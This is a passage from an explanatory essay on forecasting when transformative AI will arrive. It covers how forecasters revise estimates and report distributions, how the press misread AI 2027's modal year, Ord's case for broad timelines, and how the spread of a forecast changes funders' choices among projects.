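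Revising in both directions suggests that a forecaster isn't biased in one direction, but they may still overreact to new results. If a sound forecaster starts at probability p, the squares of their revisions should add up to p(1 − p), on average, by the time the question resolves. Starting from 50%, the total is 0.25, equivalent to 25 moves of ten percentage points each. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. If his November evidence raised that to 80%, that revision would account for 0.09 of the 0.25. A sound forecaster could make one such move, but not several large moves back and forth.

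The Forecasting Research Institute can now begin to apply the test to LEAP. In spring 2026 it repeated a question about AI's effect on society by 2040 that it had asked in the panel's first wave in summer 2025. Changes in the answers are easier to interpret than changes in the Metaculus average because the date is fixed and many of the same people answer.

### From benchmarks to transformative AI

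Forecasters have badly underestimated AI's scores on some benchmarks, but Todd and most others correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. Yet if they had known in early 2025 that AI would score 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, many would probably have expected a larger economic effect. They may have made two errors that cancelled out, underestimating AI's abilities and overestimating how quickly a given ability would change the economy.

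Revenue also grew much faster than expected, which is evidence against that explanation, because companies don't pay tens of billions of dollars for benchmark scores. But even $100 billion a year is a small fraction of the American economy, so revenue can multiply several times before it has much effect on GDP.

The kind of task also matters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it turned out to be about 20 times as long. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, the horizon was a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. The horizon on easily checked tasks was therefore 40 to 60 times as long as on ordinary company work, a gap of between five and six doublings, or almost two years of progress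 at four months per doubling.

Forecasters who were wrong about benchmarks should revise their arrival dates more for some milestones than for others. TED-AI is defined by ability, so small effects on GDP don't count heavily against an early date, and AI's results in mathematics are direct evidence about it. Ord's threshold for transformative AI includes a doubling of the pace of scientific and technological progress, which may depend on experiments and manufacturing as well as on AI's ability.

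Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, and AI reached 94% in about a quarter of the time he had allowed. A forecaster can adjust for such faster progress by splitting the wait for transformative AI into two parts. Suppose an 8-year wait consists of four years of progress in the abilities that benchmarks measure, followed by four years to overcome other obstacles. If the measured abilities improve four times as fast as expected and the other obstacles take as long as before, the wait falls to five years. Dividing the whole wait by four would give two years, but that assumes the other obstacles also take a quarter of the time.

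## Reporting the distribution and planning with it

A forecast is useful to other people only if it specifies which event it covers and lets them find the probabilities that matter for their plans. A single estimate such as "eight years" does neither.

### What to publish

Suppose the forecaster whose lognormal starts in January 2027, with a median of 8 years and a σ of 1.08, also gives a 5% chance that transformative AI never arrives. The whole forecast fits in a short table.

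| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Milestone | AI that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress |
| Starting date | 1 January 2027 |
| Conditions | No deliberate slowdown |
| Never-mass | 5% |
| 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles | January 2029, August 2035 and 2073 |
| Chance by coming presidential inaugurations | 10% by January 2029, 38% by January 2033, 55% by January 2037 |
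| Chance of arrival after 2099 | 2% |
| Where the numbers come from | The forecaster stated the 5%, and percentiles of 2 and 32 years if AI does arrive. The fitted curve supplies the rest. |

These percentiles include the never-mass, the probability that transformative AI never arrives, so there is a 10% chance that it arrives after 2073 or not at all. The 90th percentile is very sensitive to the never-mass. It is 32 years from the start with no never-mass, 46 years with 5% and 71 years with 8%. With 10%, there is no finite 90th percentile.

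The best milestone depends on the decision the forecast is meant to inform. It is easier to check whether AI can replace 99% of remote jobs than whether it has transformed the world. But the date of the 99% milestone could depend on a few jobs that are reserved for people by law or habit, and those jobs matter little to someone asking how long they have to prepare.

Forecasters also need to give probabilities as numbers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans was "most likely" to come in 2026 or 2027. A month later, according to Forethought, he described similar abilities as "possibly" arriving by then. "Most likely" could mean that the chance is above 50%, or only that the distribution peaks in those years. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* finds the same ambiguity in the company's official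 forecast, noting that only some of Anthropic's statements sound like a probability above 50%.

A precise probability of arrival by one date can still leave the median unclear. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. In January 2026 his group, AI Futures Project, reconstructed his record in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and guessed that this answer meant a median of about 2070. A lognormal gives that median only if σ is about 1.6. With a σ of 1.08, the same answer implies a median of 2057.

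Forecasters who use a simulation should say whether they are reporting its output or their own judgement. In January 2026, Lifland's adjustments made his median for Automated Coder later than his model's. His median for TED-AI, however, was about 1.5 years earlier than the model's, because the model left out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy.

### Why the mean is undefined

The table omits the mean because a forecast that gives any probability to AI never arriving has no finite mean. In the example, the cases in which AI arrives contribute 0.95 × 14.4, or 13.7 years. The LessWrong post *what do you mean by a two year agi timeline* describes two ways to treat the other 5%. If "never" counts as an infinitely long wait, the mean is infinite. If "never" has no arrival time, the mean is undefined because those cases have no value to average.

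Replacing "never" with a very late date doesn't solve the problem, because the mean then depends on the date chosen. Counting "never" as 100 years gives a mean of 18.7 years, and counting it as 1,000 years gives 63.7. The mean conditional on arrival is 14.4 years. It would still be 14.4 years if the never-mass were 50%, so anyone who reports it has to give the never-mass as well.

*what do you mean by a two year agi timeline* guesses that most people who mention a "two-year timeline" mean the median, since Metaculus, Epoch AI and the AI Impacts surveys define their headline dates as medians. But a commenter replied that he usually thinks of the mode, which makes timelines look shorter. The forecaster in the example could truthfully give a timeline of 2.5 years (the mode), 8.5 years (the median) or 14 years (the conditional mean).

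### How AI 2027's most likely year became its prediction

Journalists confused the mode and the median when they covered *AI 2027*. By the time the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Astral Codex Ten explained that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying.

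In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote on X that his forecast was now "around 2030", and he and his colleagues added a note to the scenario's foreword saying that 2027 had been their mode. The AI Futures Model followed in December. In January, several newspapers reported that the forecasters had postponed their prediction. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a reprint of the Guardian's report, opened by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

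He had moved his forecast later, but by less than the coverage suggested. This table follows the group's convention and treats a year given without a month as the middle of that year.

| Comparison | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode with mode | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Median with median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
| Old mode with new median | 2027 | December 2030 | About 3.5 years |

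According to the AI Futures Project, four newspapers compared the old mode with a date from the new model's website. That date came from setting every input to its median, which can give a noticeably different result from the median of the simulated dates. The articles attributed the date to Kokotajlo, but the inputs were Lifland's. Lifland's median for AGI was then January 2035, four years later than Kokotajlo's.

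Some of the articles included the information needed to avoid the mistake. The Irish Examiner described 2027 as a "most likely" guess and added that some of the team expected a longer wait. The Independent quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published.

The forecasters accepted part of the blame because they had not reported their old medians or new mode very prominently. They said in a comment on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that they had written to each publication, but only one replied, and it denied any error.

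In November, Lifland and colleagues reversed the delay and announced that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 "after all". Readers could easily misread that headline too, because the forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 but were much less sure that TED-AI would arrive that year.

### Whether the authors should have named the mode

Critics of the title "AI 2027" argue that people outside the field take a named year as a firm prediction, and that if 2027 ends without transformative AI, they will dismiss the authors and perhaps everyone else who warns about AI. Some critics would have preferred 2029 or 2030, between Kokotajlo's median and Lifland's. Ord expects some of this backlash in 2027 because so many news outlets reported the scenario as a precise prediction.

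Lifland defended the choice in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. The date had matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, and it was close to the year each member thought most likely. A scenario also has to include details that are individually unlikely. The team gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that their fictional AI develops. If the year had a 20% chance of being right and the goals an independent 15% chance, the chance of both being right would be 3%.

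Another defence is that people should hear about a serious danger that could come soon, even if it will probably come later. On this view, a forecaster may put the mode in the headline if it lies between about the 15th and 85th percentiles and the text is open about doing so. *AI 2027* falls within that range if it was roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, as its authors suggested. A lognormal's mode falls within it only when σ is below about 1.04.

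Scenarios written in stages also tend to finish early. Suppose a story has four independent stages, each with a lognormal duration with a median of one year and a σ of 0.8. The most likely duration of each stage is just over six months, so a story that uses it for every stage finishes after 2.1 years. The median for the whole process is nearly five years, and the chance of finishing within 2.1 years is below 5%. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time. That can't fully explain its early date, since Kokotajlo's median was 2027 before they started, but the tendency to finish early is a reason for any scenario writer to publish the median next to the story's date.

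### Ord's case for broad timelines

In the Forethought essay, Ord argues that everyone should have a broad distribution instead of choosing between early and late dates. Well-informed experts disagree by decades, and most of them give wide ranges themselves. Someone with a narrow forecast has to believe that equally well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to have the better forecast.

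Ord uses Kokotajlo's older TED-AI forecast to show what planning for a single date leaves out. In that forecast, TED-AI had a 28% chance of arriving during the current presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. A government that prepared only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong period. Ord thinks that almost everyone who heard the median, "four years", would take it to mean three to five years, but Kokotajlo gave that range only about an 18% chance.

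Ord warns policymakers against picking whichever credible date suits them. He compares this to a mayor ignoring a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year because experts also consider it credible that it won't. He also warns against waiting until the date is clear, since by then there may be time only for crude responses. He wants governments, academics and civil society to prepare more for early arrival. He thinks that people who already work on AI risk prepare heavily for it, and that some may be betting on it rather than just hedging against it.

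If transformative AI arrives late, it will also arrive under different political and commercial conditions. By 2035 the United States will have had two more presidential elections, other companies may lead in AI, and China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry in response to American export controls. Ord therefore recommends that plans for late arrival depend less on today's politicians and companies. He also advises people to avoid statements that would discredit them if transformative AI took a long time to arrive.

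His main practical conclusion is that slow projects are still worth doing. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and that transformative AI has about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He makes a similar case for founding research fields, training students and building organisations, whose effects can compound. Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities, grew to more than 10,000 members in 17 years.

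The 80% is right if the book's benefit comes all at once in year five, or if the book only has to be in circulation before AI arrives. If the benefit is instead spread evenly over years 5 to 15 and stops when AI arrives, the book keeps about 58% of its value under a lognormal that matches Ord's 10th percentile and median. The same lognormal gives a 43% chance of arrival within ten years, so a project that delivers its benefit after ten years would need to be about 1.8 times as valuable to match one that delivers it immediately. That penalty is manageable if, as Ord suggests, a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

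The penalty is much larger under a forecast with earlier dates. Under Kokotajlo's older distribution, a five-year project begun in early 2026 loses about half its value.

### Arguments for concentrating on early arrival

Some people agree with Ord that the distribution is broad but still think most work on AI risk should focus on early arrival. They argue that it is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one, and that early arrival is more dangerous because people will have had less time to prepare. Ord accepts the related point that each person's work may count for more now, because fewer people work on these problems than will later.

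Their other argument is that work aimed at early arrival is more transferable. A method of monitoring AI systems that is ready in 2028 would probably still help in 2040, but a research field that matures in 2040 would be too late if AI arrives in 2028. This seems right for many technical tools, but less so for work that depends on a particular government or company. Some plans for early arrival could also do harm if AI comes late. For example, companies have used the expectation of early arrival to justify building powerful AI quickly, on the grounds that careful developers should be in the lead.

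Others think the evidence now supports a narrower distribution than Ord's. In November, Lifland and colleagues put most of their probability for a superhuman AI researcher in a single year. The recent underestimates that Todd documented are a good reason to move a forecast earlier, but errors in one direction don't by themselves justify narrowing it.

The November forecast also leaves planners with a lot of uncertainty. It gives a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI arrives in 2028 or later, and it assumes no deliberate slowdown. If a planner starts from a 50% chance of arrival before 2028 and thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that delays TED-AI to 2028 or later, the chance of arrival before 2028 falls to 35%. The forecasters' views have also changed quickly. Ten months earlier, their medians for AGI were December 2030 (Kokotajlo) and January 2035 (Lifland). On this evidence, a planner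 could reasonably move a lot of effort towards 2027 and 2028, but stopping all slower work would be a large risk.

### Two forecasts with the same median

Suppose a funder is choosing among three projects. Each has its full value if it is ready before transformative AI arrives and no value otherwise. Two advisers say "eight years", but their forecasts are lognormal distributions with different spreads, one with a σ of 0.5 and the other with a σ of 1.5. The projects' values are in arbitrary units.

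| Project | Time needed | Value if ready in time | Expected value, σ = 0.5 | Expected value, σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan | 1 year | 6 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Training programme | 5 years | 8 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| New research field | 20 years | 25 | 0.8 | 6.8 |

The training programme looks best under the narrow forecast, which gives an 83% chance that AI takes more than five years to arrive. It ranks last under the wide forecast. The wide forecast's early tail lowers the chance of finishing the programme in time to 62%, and its late tail raises the chance of building the research field in time from 3% to 27%. A funder who knew only the shared median couldn't tell which project to support.

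The choice of distribution family can also change the decision, even when two forecasts share a median and an early percentile, as the Weibull and Fréchet curves fitted earlier do. The emergency plan is best under the Weibull, with an expected value of 5.8, compared with 2.3 for the research field. The research field is best under the Fréchet, with an expected value of 6.7.

The probability that transformative AI never arrives needs to be treated separately from the probability that it arrives very late. If the projects help only when AI arrives, a 5% chance that it never does reduces all three expected values by 5% and leaves their order unchanged. A funder who mistakenly counted "never" as very late arrival would raise the research field's expected value under the narrow forecast from 0.8 to 2.0.

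The ranking of the plans also depends on whether early work stays useful. The example assumes that the emergency plan keeps its full value however late AI arrives. If the plan became obsolete after ten years, its expected value would fall to 4.0 under the narrow forecast and 2.9 under the wide one, where it would become the worst of the three.

A funder with a large budget can support all three. Suppose that each project's value grows with the square root of its funding, so that quadrupling the money doubles the value. Assume also that the emergency plan doesn't become obsolete. Under the narrow forecast, the best division is 45% for the emergency plan, 54% for the training programme and 1% for the research field. Under the wide forecast, the shares are 30%, 25% and 45%, in the same order.
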